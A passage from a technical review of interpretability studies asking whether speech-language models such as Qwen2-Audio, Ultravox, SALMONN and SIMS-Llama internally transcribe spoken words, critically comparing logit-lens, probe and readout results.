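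The chance of a random match depends heavily on the threshold. Nine tokens could easily contain 20 phones. Suppose those phones are drawn at random from 40 equally common ones, and the word being matched has four different phones. By a rough calculation, the string contains at least two of the word's phones in the right order about 36% of the time, and at least three about 4% of the time.

The models are also hard to compare because they use different numbers of tokens for the same length of speech. A word lasting a third of a second gets about eight tokens in Qwen2-Audio, four in Phi-4-Multimodal and one in SALMONN, so Qwen2-Audio has the most chances to pass each check. The check for sound-alike spellings also comes last, so a model that produces few translations leaves more words to match by sound, and some of those match by accident.

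Chance is unlikely to explain all of Phi-4-Multimodal's matches. Its tokens for the Italian word "desiderio" include "desider", "ior" and "io", and it has fewer tokens per word than Qwen2-Audio that could match by chance. A simple control would be to score each word against the tokens from a different word. Without that control, the contrast between meanings and sounds is believable, but the measured size of each group is not reliable.

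### Words the comparison misses

Half of the words match nothing, but they cannot all be missing from what the language model receives, because the models can transcribe the same recordings when asked. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. For English, it was 15% for Qwen2-Audio, 27% for Phi-4-Multimodal and 43% for SALMONN. For French, it was 20% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal.

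These language models get all their information about a recording through the adapter. They can infer some missing words from context, but hardly half of a sentence, so most of the unmatched words must be present in the adapter's output in some other form.

SALMONN's error rate for French was 92%, mainly because only 12% of its attempts were in French. Some attempts were coherent translations, such as "no longer works" for "ne marche plus", so SALMONN had evidently received the content of the speech even when it failed to reproduce the wording.

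Ògúnrèmí and colleagues also used linear probes to study what the adapter passes on. They averaged the vectors over each phone or word and trained classifiers to identify it from the average. For whole sentences, they ranked pairs by the cosine similarity of their averaged vectors and scored how well the ranking agreed with human judgements of similarity in meaning, with 1 being perfect agreement.

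| Vectors tested | Phone accuracy | Word accuracy | Agreement on sentence similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Audio encoder | 84.3% | 78.3% | 0.09 |
| Qwen2-Audio adapter | 74.2% | 69.7% | 0.13 |
| Whisper Large v2 (SALMONN's speech encoder) | 84.3% | 52.9% | 0.47 |
| SALMONN adapter | 69.7% | 38.8% | 0.63 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal encoder | 30.8% | 12.3% | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal adapter | 32.4% | 32.3% | 0.54 |

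The researchers conclude that the adapters in the Whisper-based models lose some detail about phones and words, that Phi-4-Multimodal's adapter gains such detail, and that all three adapters gain information about meaning. "Gain" can only mean that the information becomes easier to read. Phi-4-Multimodal's adapter receives the sound only through the encoder, so the information that raised word accuracy from 12.3% to 32.3% was already in the encoder's output, in a form that the linear probe couldn't use.

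In Qwen2-Audio, word accuracy falls from 78.3% to 69.7%. This drop more likely comes from the pooling before the adapter, which halves the number of vectors, or from the way the probes were trained, than from the adapter's linear layer. That layer turns 1,280 numbers into 4,096, which normally destroys no information, because another linear step can undo it and a linear probe could learn that step.

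SALMONN's reported phone accuracy of 69.7% is harder to explain. If three or four phones share one adapter output, a probe must give the same answer for every phone that falls entirely within that output.

Qwen2-Audio's results are also mixed. Its adapter gives the best word accuracy of the three but by far the worst agreement on sentence similarity, even though many of its nearest tokens match the speech in meaning. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that its short outputs may leave room for information about how the words were spoken. Another possible explanation is that its vectors share a large common component, which may have remained in the sentence comparison because the researchers mention subtracting the mean only for the nearest-token search.

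The amount of transcription left to the language model probably varies a good deal between systems. At the first layer measured, Billa's character probe recovers about half of the characters in Qwen2-Audio and almost none in Ultravox. Billa attributes Qwen2-Audio's higher score to cross-attention, but Qwen2-Audio has no cross-attention, so the score must have another cause, perhaps how its developers trained the encoder.

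## Spoken words appearing in the middle layers without transcription training

In a model like Qwen2-Audio, an encoder taken from a speech recogniser may supply nearly finished words. The interleaved models that Sternberg and colleagues study have no such encoder. Their speech input comes from a version of HuBERT trained on recordings without transcripts, and reaches the language model as a series of numbers between 1 and 500, one for each speech unit. If the written word "France" appears in the hidden states while someone is saying it, the language model must have learned the connection between the speech units and the written word itself. This study is therefore the most direct evidence so far that latent transcription can arise without transcription training.

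### How the training sequences are built

The main model in the study is SIMS-Llama-3.2-3B, one of a family of models that Maimon and colleagues trained to measure how interleaved models improve with size and data. They started from the roughly three-billion-parameter version of Meta's text model Llama 3.2 and trained it further on speech and text.

An interleaved sequence represents randomly chosen stretches of a recording as speech units and the rest as text. Whisper supplies the text and the timing of each word, and a marker at every switch shows whether speech or text comes next. In a recording of 100 words, about 30 become speech units and 70 become text. Speech still fills most of the sequence because each spoken word takes about six units.

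Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024) developed this way of choosing stretches in *Scaling Speech-Text Pre-training with Synthetic Interleaved Data*. They found that a speech share of 20% to 40% worked well and that performance dropped considerably below or above that range.

Interleaved sequences make up a third of the main model's training tokens, and the rest are pure speech and pure text. After a speech unit, the next item is always another speech unit or a marker, so training never rewards the model for outputting a word at a speech position.

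### The test recordings

Sternberg and colleagues wrote 282 short prompts with one obvious ending each, such as "The color of grass is" (green) and "The month that comes after January is" (February). The largest of the 13 categories are simple arithmetic (58 prompts), opposites (35) and capital cities (30). They converted the prompts to audio with the speech synthesiser Kokoro and used Whisper to get the timing of each word.

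Synthetic speech is clean, and these prompts are repetitive. If all 30 capital-city prompts follow the pattern "The capital of France is", a model whose states decode to "capital" gets credit for that word 30 times. The researchers therefore also test 2,100 natural utterances from seven collections, including audiobooks, TED talks, parliamentary speeches and spoken descriptions of photographs.

### From speech to text and back

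The main model has 28 layers. Before looking for particular words, Sternberg and colleagues use the logit lens to measure how much probability goes to text tokens versus speech units. With spoken input, speech units dominate at the input and in the first two layers. Text tokens dominate from about layer 2 to layer 25, and speech units dominate again in layers 26 to 28. When the input is written text, text tokens dominate throughout.

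The model returns to speech because it has to predict the next speech unit, but this objective doesn't require it to go through text first. A plausible explanation is that the middle layers of Llama 3.2 already processed written language before speech training began, so converting speech into a similar format was easier than developing a separate one. Similarly, Wendler and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 2 uses English-centred representations in its middle layers when working in other languages.

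The text vocabulary is much larger than the set of 500 speech units, so text could have a higher total probability just because it has more tokens. But the pattern is the same when the researchers count only the 200 highest-scoring tokens at each position.

Nguyen and colleagues had already found something similar in SPIRIT LM by running the same sentences through the model as speech and as text and comparing the hidden states for matching words. The similarity increased between layer 2 and layer 20. They found no such alignment in a version trained without interleaving. This result doesn't show that the states decode to the right words, but it comes from a different group and model and doesn't depend on the output layer.

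### How many words can be recovered

A state that points towards text may still point to the wrong word, so Sternberg and colleagues use cumulative Recall@k to count the spoken words they can recover. For the main model, the logit lens ranks the right token first for 37% of the words in the prompts, in the top five for 55%, in the top ten for 62% and in the top 30 for 74%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 640 words, of which the top-ten rule finds 396. The full set of 282 prompts must contain more than 640 words, so the figures apparently cover only part of it.

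Comparison words of similar frequency score far lower. The signal is also brief, usually appearing at only a few positions within a word.

The table gives Recall@10 for the three models that the researchers examine with all three decoding methods.

| Model and share of interleaved data | Recordings | Logit lens | Latent lens | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, one third | Prompts | 61.9% | 68.1% | 87.7% |
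| | Natural speech | 71.7% | 40.3% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.2, two thirds | Prompts | 49.0% | 71.9% | 81.7% |
| | Natural speech | 57.7% | 51.7% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5, one third | Prompts | 32.9% | 58.7% | 87.1% |
| | Natural speech | 40.8% | 43.6% | 88.0% |

The result doesn't depend on synthetic speech, since the logit lens recovers more words from the natural recordings than from the synthetic prompts in all three models. This may be because the recordings have longer sentences, which provide more context, or because they contain more words that are easy to decode.

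Five of the seven collections of natural speech also supplied training data for the models, which could have made those recordings easier. The other two are VCTK, in which many speakers read sentences aloud, and Flickr8k, the photograph descriptions. In the main model, linear probes recover 97% of the words in VCTK and 88% in Flickr8k, compared with 82% to 95% in the other five, so familiarity with a collection doesn't seem to explain much of the probes' success.

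The three models score almost the same with a probe, at 82% to 89%, but range from 33% to 72% with the logit lens. Word identity seems to be about equally available in all three, but its format matches the output layer more closely in some than in others. On natural speech, the output layer decodes Qwen2.5's states to the right word only about half as often as a trained probe does.

The probe's 88% may be too high, because the probe could have learned some of the mapping from sound to word during its own training. The logit lens's 62% is therefore better evidence for latent transcription.

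The latent lens gives yet another ranking, with the two-thirds model ahead of the main one on both kinds of recording. It also does worse on natural speech in every model, likely because its list of candidates includes all the words being tested. With 2,100 varied utterances, that list is probably much longer, so the right word competes with more words for a place in the top ten.

All three methods find the spoken words most often in the middle layers. When each layer is scored separately, recall is highest there and falls towards the output, so the pattern cannot come from adding up successes over successive layers.

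### A revised claim about the order of events

The abstract of the paper's first version gave a figure of 77% for latent transcription and described the model as transcribing the current word and then predicting the next one in text. The current abstract gives no overall percentage. The 77% presumably rests on a looser criterion than the figures in the table, since it exceeds even the 74% that the logit lens reaches for the main model when any of the top 30 candidates can count as a match. The share of words that someone could read off as the top candidate is 37%, and even that allows a search over every layer and position.

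Sternberg and colleagues have also withdrawn their claim that transcription comes before prediction. They don't find this order consistently across the whole set of prompts, and they now suggest that the two may overlap. A fixed order would have made the model resemble a cascade internally, with one group of layers producing the transcript and the next continuing it. Without that order, the same layers could hold both the current word and a guess at what follows, with neither computed from the other.

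### What the training has to include

To find out where latent transcription comes from, Sternberg and colleagues trained variants of the three-billion-parameter Llama model with different starting weights and data. They tested each variant with the logit lens.

| Starting weights | Training data | Recall@1 | Recall@10 | Recall@30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text model | One third interleaved (official model) | 37.2% | 61.9% | 73.8% |
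| Text model | One third interleaved (their own version) | 32.7% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Text model | Two thirds interleaved | 27.3% | 49.1% | 65.0% |
| Text model | Five sixths interleaved | 0.0% | 2.7% | 17.0% |
| Text model | Speech and text, not interleaved | 0.2% | 3.8% | 18.9% |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| Random | Speech and text, not interleaved | 0.0% | 5.8% | 25.3% |
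| Random | One third interleaved | 0.0% | 2.2% | 15.6% |

Latent transcription is strong only in models that start from a text model and also train on interleaved data, and not in all of those. The official model and the researchers' own version of it use the same proportions of data and perform comparably on standard speech tests, yet their Recall@10 differs by 13 points. Smaller differences in the table, such as the two-thirds model's lead of two words out of 640 over the researchers' own one-third model, are therefore not worth interpreting. The gap between about 50% and about 3% is much too large to dismiss this way.

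A low score, however, could mean either that the states don't represent the word or that they represent it in a format the output layer can't read, as seems to be the case for many words in Qwen2.5. The speech-only model is the clearest example of this ambiguity. Text tokens never occur in its speech training, so it learns to give them low probability, and speech units can fill the top ten. We would expect a result close to its one success in 640 words whether or not it could tell the words apart. There are other reasons to think that such models are weak on language. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* describes speech-only models, including those that start from a text model, as still limited on tasks involving linguistic content.

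 The same 2026 paper gives this weakness as a reason for adding explicit text supervision to speech training.

The comparison with models that started from random weights can't separate the effect of text pretraining from the effect of far more training overall. The official Llama model was trained on only about three billion tokens of speech and text, according to the formula Maimon and colleagues use for compute budgets. That is enough to adapt a model already pretrained on English text, but very little for training one from random weights.

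Nguyen and colleagues trained a randomly initialised version of SPIRIT LM on 100 billion tokens, roughly thirty times as many. They tested whether it could choose the right written ending for a spoken story. On the easier of two sets of stories, it was right 88.1% of the time, against 88.6% for the version that started from Llama 2. With enough interleaved data, a model can apparently learn to connect speech and text without starting from a pretrained text model. But Nguyen and colleagues did not look for decodable words in the randomly initialised version, and pretraining mattered much more on another task. After 25,000 training steps, the pretrained version could classify spoken requests from a few examples with over 75% accuracy, while the randomly initialised one was below 20%.

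Nobody has explained why latent transcription nearly disappears when interleaved data reaches five sixths of the mixture. Sternberg and colleagues have suggested that so much interleaving may shift the training distribution or leave the model with too little pure speech and pure text. If the rest of the data is split evenly between speech and text, pure text falls from a sixth of the mixture when two thirds is interleaved to a twelfth when five sixths is. It would be surprising if that alone cut Recall@10 from 49% to 3%, especially since the interleaved sequences also contain plenty of text. Only one model was trained on this mixture, so its training run may also have gone wrong. A probe or the latent lens could show whether the words are missing or only stored in another format.

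### How far "no transcription training" holds

Sternberg and colleagues are right that the objective never requires a transcript, but the training data depends on transcripts throughout. Whisper, a speech recogniser, produced the text in the interleaved sequences, and about 70% of the words in each of those recordings appear as transcribed text, in order between the stretches of speech.

Although no word appears as both speech and text within one sequence, the same word in the same recording can appear in both forms over the course of training. Maimon and colleagues used the same recordings for the pure speech data and the interleaved data, so a word written as text in one sequence may occur as speech units in another. They also drew a new pattern of speech and text each time they interleaved a recording again. In two full passes with independent patterns, 42% of the words would appear once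 as speech and once as text (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

The models seem more likely to learn to transcribe from context than by matching up these copies, which can be billions of tokens apart. Recognising a spoken word helps a model predict the written words that follow. Over many sequences, the speech units for "France" also occur among the same written words as "France" itself, so a model that treats the two alike will make better predictions. Learning to predict text therefore indirectly trains the model to recognise spoken words, even if it never has to write them down.

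Nguyen and colleagues trained SPIRIT LM on interleaved speech and text, without a transcription task. They then gave the model ten examples of speech with its transcript and asked it to transcribe another recording. Its word error rate on clean audiobook speech was 21.9%. Adding explicit examples of transcription and speech synthesis to the training reduced the error rate to 6.0%. Interleaving alone evidently creates a usable but fairly rough link between spoken and written words.

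Explicit transcription training seems to matter less than interleaving for answering spoken questions. Zeng and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on pure text, pure speech, and paired examples for transcription and speech synthesis. Its written answers to spoken questions from the Web Questions test were correct 0.3% of the time, rising to 32.2% when interleaved data was added. In a smaller model trained with interleaved data, removing the paired examples lowered accuracy only from 17.6% to 17.0%. However, Zeng and colleagues make their speech units with a network derived from a speech recogniser, so even the model without paired examples benefits from transcription training. The models that Sternberg and colleagues study are a cleaner test because their speech units come from HuBERT, which is trained without transcripts.

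### Latent transcription and factual knowledge

If the middle layers turn speech into text, this might let a model recall facts it learned from written text. Sternberg and colleagues look for this connection by giving each model two spoken statements, such as "The color of a banana is yellow" and "The color of a banana is red". The model is correct if it assigns a higher probability to the true statement, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

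Models with more latent transcription tend to be more accurate on the facts. The models' rankings by Recall@10 for the current word and by accuracy on the facts have a Spearman correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean an identical order. The reported p-value of 0.005 corresponds to 14 models.

This is weak evidence that latent transcription helps models recall facts. The 14 models differ in size, starting weights, training data and amount of training, and several of these could raise both scores. Text pretraining is the most obvious candidate, because it gives a model both facts about bananas and middle layers that work with written words. The models are also closely related, so they provide less information than 14 independent cases would. Sternberg and colleagues present the result as an association. They have not tested the causal claim by training or altering a model to increase latent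 transcription and then checking whether its answers improve.

Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, come closer to a causal test, using SPIRIT LM. They take prompts such as "The capital of Italy is" and add noise to the part of the input that represents "Italy", which makes the right answer less likely. They then restore one internal component at a time to its value from the undisturbed run and measure how much of the answer's probability returns:

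> indirect effect = P(answer, with noise and one component restored) − P(answer, with noise)

If noise lowers the probability of "Rome" from 60% to 5% and restoring one component raises it to 35%, that component's indirect effect is 30 percentage points.

The effects are strong around the subject of the sentence for written prompts, and nearly identical to those in the original Llama 2. They are much weaker and more spread out for spoken prompts, although some effect around the subject remains. The interleaved model therefore seems to only partly use the text model's mechanisms for recalling facts when the prompt is spoken.

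The size of the drop is hard to interpret. "Italy" may be a single token in writing but several units in speech, so restoring the state at one speech position restores a smaller part of the word. Modica and colleagues also suggest that the states for speech and text may point in similar directions but differ in length, which could stop later layers from processing them in the same way. The latent lens compares only directions, so it would count such states as a good match.

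The main model's test results are another reason for caution. Maimon and colleagues had it choose between two endings for short stories, with several synthetic voices reading the spoken versions. It chose correctly 73.0% of the time for written stories and 58.2% for spoken ones, and guessing would give 50%. Sternberg and colleagues ask why this gap is so large if the model works in text. They suggest that errors in the latent transcription could be responsible, or that transcribing takes up layers the model would otherwise use to process the story. A third possibility is that speech spreads each word over too many positions, which makes the language harder to reason about.

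## How closely the decoded text matches the reference transcript

Errors in the latent transcription may explain part of the gap between spoken and written stories. The recall figures for interleaved models don't measure how common those errors are, because the figures come from searching for words already known.

### From findable words to a transcript

Suppose someone says "The capital of France is", and each of the five words covers six audio positions. If each word's token ranks first at just one of its six positions, a search finds all five words and Recall@1 is 100%. But writing down the top token at all 30 positions would give the five right words and up to 25 others. Extra words count as errors, so the word error rate could be as high as 500%.

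To do better, a readout needs rules, fixed in advance, for choosing the layer, skipping positions that hold no word, merging repeats and joining the pieces of long words. The results of Sternberg and colleagues suggest that such rules would miss many words. In their main model, when the right token appears in a layer's top ten, it appears at only one or two positions 82% of the time. Reading only the first position of each word recovers 9% of words, and reading the last quarter of each word's span recovers 39%.

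Decoding from a single layer also misses words. Of the words that reach the top ten at some layer, only 38% stay there for at least five consecutive layers and 17% for at least ten, in a model with 28 layers. Even these figures depend on knowing where each word begins and ends, which Whisper identified from the audio.

There appears to be no published word error rate for text decoded directly from a speech-language model's audio positions. The nearest equivalent comes from ordinary speech recognisers. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two English recognisers from NVIDIA by passing each encoder block's output to the component that normally converts the last block's output to text. For the 18-block recogniser trained with CTC, the word error rate on clean speech was 7.85% from the last block. From every earlier block it was above 100%, and as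 high as 515%.

Yet one block before the end, a linear probe could already predict with 92% accuracy which written symbol the recogniser would output for a given frame. A readout's word error rate therefore depends on the component that reads the state as well as on what the state contains. Sayed and colleagues likewise say their result shows where the trained component can work, not where information is missing.

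### The share of decoded tokens that match

Billa's test applies the logit lens to 1,000 utterances at nine layers, takes the top token at each position, and calculates the share of these tokens that occur anywhere in the reference transcript. This is closer to transcription than a recall search, which starts from the correct word.

| Layer | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
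| 8 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 16 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| 24 | 0.149 | 0.135 |
| 28 | 0.174 | 0.226 |
| 31 | 0.342 | 0.218 |

Almost none of the decoded text matches the reference transcript until about layer 16. Even at the best layer, two thirds of the tokens decoded from Ultravox and more than three quarters of those from Qwen2-Audio do not appear in the transcript.

One recording contained the words "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", and Ultravox's states decoded to "the House of Commons in July". Billa calls this a recognisable paraphrase, but a paraphrase would have kept the date. Scored as a transcript of those seven words, the decoded text has one extra word, two wrong ones and two missing, for a word error rate of 71%.

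The matching score ignores order, repetition and missing words, so it can rank readouts in the wrong order. Here are three invented readouts of "the train to Boston leaves at nine":

| Decoded text | Share of words found in the reference | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| at to the the at | 100% | 71% |
| train Boston nine | 100% | 57% |
| the train to Austin leaves at five | 71% | 29% |

Common words are especially likely to match by chance, since "the" and "of" occur in most English sentences of more than a few words. The near-zero scores in early layers show that matches aren't automatic, but later layers may produce more of these words whatever the speaker said, and that alone would raise the score. Scoring each readout against the transcript of a different recording would show how much of the rise comes from this, but Billa reports no such baseline.

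Next-word prediction may also contribute, since layer 31 is the last or second-to-last of the 32 layers in Ultravox's language model. "In" is a reasonable guess after "House of Commons", as is "July" after "in". Some of the 0.34 could therefore come from next-word guesses that happened to appear in the transcript. Running the typed transcripts through the same language model and scoring its next-token guesses in the same way could measure this.

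The two models' scores are also hard to compare because Billa reads only the audio positions for Ultravox, but every input token for Qwen2-Audio, including any written prompt. Prompt positions mostly decode to guesses about the rest of the prompt. These guesses could lower the score, because instructions rarely resemble the recording, or raise it by sharing common words with the reference transcript. The released version of Qwen2-Audio has separate audio positions, so Billa could have read those alone.

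The match also depends on the language of the decoded text. Billa describes the text from Qwen2-Audio as fragmented and multilingual, and a correct Chinese translation of an English word counts as a miss. Such misses may be common, since Fan and colleagues found that 38.5% of the top readouts that were real words in the related model Qwen3-Omni were Chinese, even though the input was entirely English. The gap between 0.34 and 0.23 is therefore weak evidence that Ultravox transcribes more than Qwen2-Audio does.

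### Spelling out the words

The character probe, scored as 1 minus the character error rate, gives different results. Billa also ran it on Whisper's encoder as a control.

| Layer | Qwen2-Audio | Ultravox | Whisper encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 24 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 31 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

None of these scores is close to a usable transcript. The best, 0.51, means about one error for every two characters.

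Whisper's score is the most informative because its decoder writes accurate transcripts from the same final encoder states on which the probe scores only 0.26. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that the words are missing from those states. Unlike the probe, Whisper's decoder can combine information from the whole recording.

The number of audio positions also limits the score, because the probe needs at least one position for each character. Billa does not correct for differences in the number of positions per second of audio, which may explain some of the gap between Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio.

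In Ultravox, the probe's score and the share of matching tokens both rise towards the output. In Qwen2-Audio, the probe's score falls from 0.51 to 0.29 between layers 16 and 31, while the share of matching tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.22. Billa attributes the fall to the model shifting from processing the text to performing the task.

Another possibility is that the early layers mainly encode sound. English spelling follows pronunciation closely enough for a trained probe to get many letters right from sound alone, but the output layer would not decode the sound into words. Later layers would then replace the sound with word-like content. This would improve the output layer's decoding but make letters harder for the spelling probe to identify. A probe trained to identify phones at each layer could help test this by showing whether phones become harder to identify at the same depth as letters.

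### Giving the decoded text to another model

An imperfect readout may still contain enough information for a particular task. To test this, Billa decodes the text at layer 31 of Ultravox and gives it, with the same prompt, to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the language model inside Ultravox. The copy has no access to the audio or to Ultravox's hidden states.

The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

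> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The score is 1 when the answers are identical and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. For comparison, Billa gives the same language model a Whisper transcript.

| Task | Agreement with Ultravox, from decoded text | Agreement with Ultravox, from Whisper's transcript | Accuracy from decoded text | Ultravox's own accuracy |
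| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topic, 4 choices | 0.943 | 0.933 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Sentiment, 2 choices | 0.141 | 0.737 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
| Commonsense question, 5 choices | 0.253 | 0.800 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| Emotion in television dialogue, 7 choices | 0.154 | 0.556 | 22.4% | 42.1% |

If all the answers to a task are equally common, these kappas mean the copy gives the same answer as Ultravox for about 96% of the news items, 57% of the sentiment examples and 40% of the commonsense questions.

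The copy can do well on news, although only a third of the decoded tokens match the transcript, because a single keyword can be enough to identify the topic. Billa gives "terrorism", "football" and "stocks" as examples. The speaker doesn't have to say the keyword. If a report only names two football teams but the states decode to "football", the copy will still choose sport.

Sentiment depends more on exact wording. If the speaker says "not a funny film" and the readout contains "funny film", the topic is intact but the opinion is reversed. On sentiment, the copy is right 51.3% of the time, about the same as chance. Commonsense questions also depend on how the words relate to one another.

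On the emotion task, Whisper's transcripts lead to much better agreement with Ultravox than the decoded text does (0.556 against 0.154), so Ultravox is evidently responding in large part to the words. Billa treats this task as a control that should fail, on the grounds that text can't convey emotional tone, but the decoded text's low score looks like another sign that the text is poor.

Ultravox may still represent the full wording. It gets 84.2% on sentiment, so its states must contain the negations and intensifiers, or their effect on the meaning, in some form. They could be in other layers, further down the list of candidates, or in a format that the logit lens can't read. The high agreement on news also doesn't show that Ultravox relies on the decoded keywords. Erasure experiments could test whether it does.

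### Partial words and mishearings

Some of the wrong words have a recognisable origin. Sternberg and colleagues looked at individual recordings and found that a decoded word often builds up as the speaker says it:

| Spoken word | Decoded along the way |
| --- | --- |
| kingdom | king |
| white | why |
| lime | lie |
| Pakistan | pack, then "istan" |
| teacher | tea, then teach |

These partial matches are expected from a model with no access to later audio. When only the start of "white" has arrived, "why" fits the sound as well as anything does. "King" could be just the first letters of "kingdom", but the spellings of "white" and "Pakistan" don't start with "why" and "pack". In those two cases, the model seems to be matching the sound so far to a whole word.

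These partial words are errors in a transcript unless they are removed. A readout that kept every new word would turn "teacher" into "tea teach teacher". Live captioning has a similar problem, and captioning software can replace its earlier guess when more audio arrives. A readout of hidden states would need a comparable rule that still kept "tea" when the speaker said "tea".

Other errors remain after the word ends. In one recording of the single word "lime", the states first decoded to "lie" and then to "line". The last sounds of "lime" and "line" are similar, and a word spoken alone has no context to tell them apart. Sternberg and colleagues present these cases as exploratory and don't count how often they occur.

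When the readout gives "line" and the reference transcript has "lime", the model may have misrecognised the word, in which case the readout correctly shows the mistake. Or the model may have recognised "lime" and the logit lens produced the wrong token. The reference transcript can't show which happened, because it records only what the speaker said. One could instead ask the model a question whose answer depends on the word, such as whether the thing is a fruit, and see which word the answer fits. For someone monitoring a voice agent, a readout that shows the agent's recognition errors is more useful than one that matches what the speaker said.

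### Right inside, wrong in writing

In the reverse case, a model would write the wrong word even though its hidden states hold the right one. *Listen to the Latents* (Hsu, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) uses hidden states to correct Phi-4-Multimodal's transcripts. It doesn't read the missing words out of those states, so it doesn't demonstrate the reverse case, although its title seems to suggest that it does.

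The method uses Phi-4-Multimodal's original text model, Phi-4-Mini, which the speech model still contains. At each step of writing a transcript, it runs the speech model on the audio and the text so far, and the text model on the text alone. It then compares the two models' hidden states by measuring the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths. For names of people, places and organisations, the two models' middle-layer states tend to point in more similar directions, and the speech model's states tend to be relatively longer. The difference is clearest in names that span several tokens.

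These measurements identify words that probably depend on meaning as well as sound, about a tenth of all tokens. For those words, the method considers five candidate continuations and scores each token with both models:

> score = 0.8 × log P(token, given audio and text so far) + 0.2 × log P(token, given text so far)

In one recording, the correction process correctly changed "all of spence slept" to "all of spain slept". The hidden states only marked where a correction might help. "Spain" came from the search through candidates and the text model's estimate of what people are likely to say. The same process also introduced errors, changing "loco" to "locarno" and "flat board" to "whiteboard".

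Averaged over eight test sets, the error rate for words in names fell to 17.69%, from 18.29% with an ordinary search over five candidates. The overall word error rate barely changed, from 6.36% to 6.35%. The successful corrections suggest that the speech model often gave the right word some probability. They do not show that the word was decodable at the audio positions, a much stronger claim that Hsu and colleagues did not examine.

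Tests of a speech recogniser provide better evidence that right answers are lost. In *When Less Is More?*, De Cristofaro, Vietti and colleagues (2026) tested a version of wav2vec2 on 48 short utterances in Campidanese Sardinian, a language they describe as unseen by the model. They removed upper layers one at a time and read phonemes, the distinctive sounds of a language, from the last remaining layer. The phoneme error rate was 36.73% with all layers and 35.40% without the top two. In 53 cases, a phoneme was correct at one of the two layers below the last but wrong or missing at the last layer.

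The final layers still corrected more phonemes than they made wrong, since the total number of correct phonemes was highest when every layer was used. The lower error rate two layers below the top apparently came from fewer extra phonemes. But the 53 cases show that a recogniser can have the right phoneme in an intermediate layer and then output the wrong one.

The closest example for speech-language models is a single recording that Fan and colleagues played to Qwen3-Omni. When asked to transcribe it word for word, the model produced only "The ote". But the logit lens ranked "water", "gate" and "scandal" first at the audio positions. If the speaker said "Watergate scandal", the hidden states encoded words missing from the model's transcript. However, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a failed transcription doesn't settle whether the words were spoken, so the model may instead have inferred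 the scandal from the rest of the recording.

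## Decoded words that were never spoken

If nobody in that recording said "Watergate", the model's hidden states contained something other than a transcript. Two general accounts of language models would lead us to expect this. According to both, the middle layers represent meanings in a form we can read as words, and we should find more there than the words of the input.

### Meanings shared between sounds and text

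Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a language model's middle layers place inputs with similar meanings close together, even if one is a sound and the other a written description. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience about a brain region that combines knowledge from the different senses. For a recording of a duck, the hypothesis predicts that

> sim( duck recording, "duck quacking" ) > sim( duck recording, "playing cello" )

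where sim is the cosine similarity between the model's hidden states for the two inputs.

The states should also be readable in whichever language dominates the model's training. When Llama 3 processes Chinese text, the logit lens gives the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 to layer 31. This experiment concerns the word the model predicts, not the word it is currently processing.

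Wu and colleagues played SALMONN 1,000 ten-second clips from VGGSound, a collection of sounds with labels such as "duck quacking". In the middle layers, the states for a clip were more similar to those for its own label than to those for other labels. The logit lens also gave the words of the right label a higher probability than those of an unrelated one. The sound of a duck quacking doesn't contain the word "duck", so this can't be transcription. But we can learn little about speech from this test, because it compares sounds with descriptions and never with a transcript.

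The researchers then tried to change the model's answers. They played it animal sounds and asked, "Is this animal a mammal?" At layer 13, they added the difference between two animal names, taken from the output layer's table. To turn a dog into a frog, for instance, one would compute

> new state = old state + α · ( row for "frog" − row for "dog" )

The answers shifted further in the intended direction as α increased. Later layers can evidently make inferences from a word-like direction at the audio positions. It is less clear whether the model normally represents a bark that way, because the researchers supplied the word themselves.

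### Words that a model reasons with

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) applies the Jacobian lens to Anthropic's Claude models and finds a small, changing set of words in the middle layers that neither repeat the input nor predict the next token. The paper argues that the model reasons with these words. It calls the set a workspace, after a theory of how information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once.

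One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The middle layers decode to "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across a larger set of such prompts, similar swaps made the expected new answer Claude Sonnet 4.5's top choice 70% of the time.

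In another experiment, more relevant to transcription, the model reads a typed list of words, and the researchers check which of them are among the top 25 in the readout at each comma. After the single word "shark", the readout includes "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". With an 80-word list from one category, nearly all 80 words appear in the readout within the first few items, including words the model hasn't read yet. With a list of unrelated words, the readout at any one comma includes only about six of the words read so far.

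The input was text, so the model could not have misheard anything. Unspoken words in a speech-language model's readout are therefore not evidence that it misheard the audio. Given the limit of about six unrelated words, a whole transcript is also unlikely to appear at a single position. It would have to be spread over many, which is where the studies of latent transcription look for it.

The workspace account also allows the reverse case, in which a model processes a word that never appears in the readout. According to Anthropic, Claude can speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar without the workspace. Recognising a common spoken word might not need the workspace either, but this is a guess, because Gurnee and colleagues didn't test audio.

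### The next word and the answer

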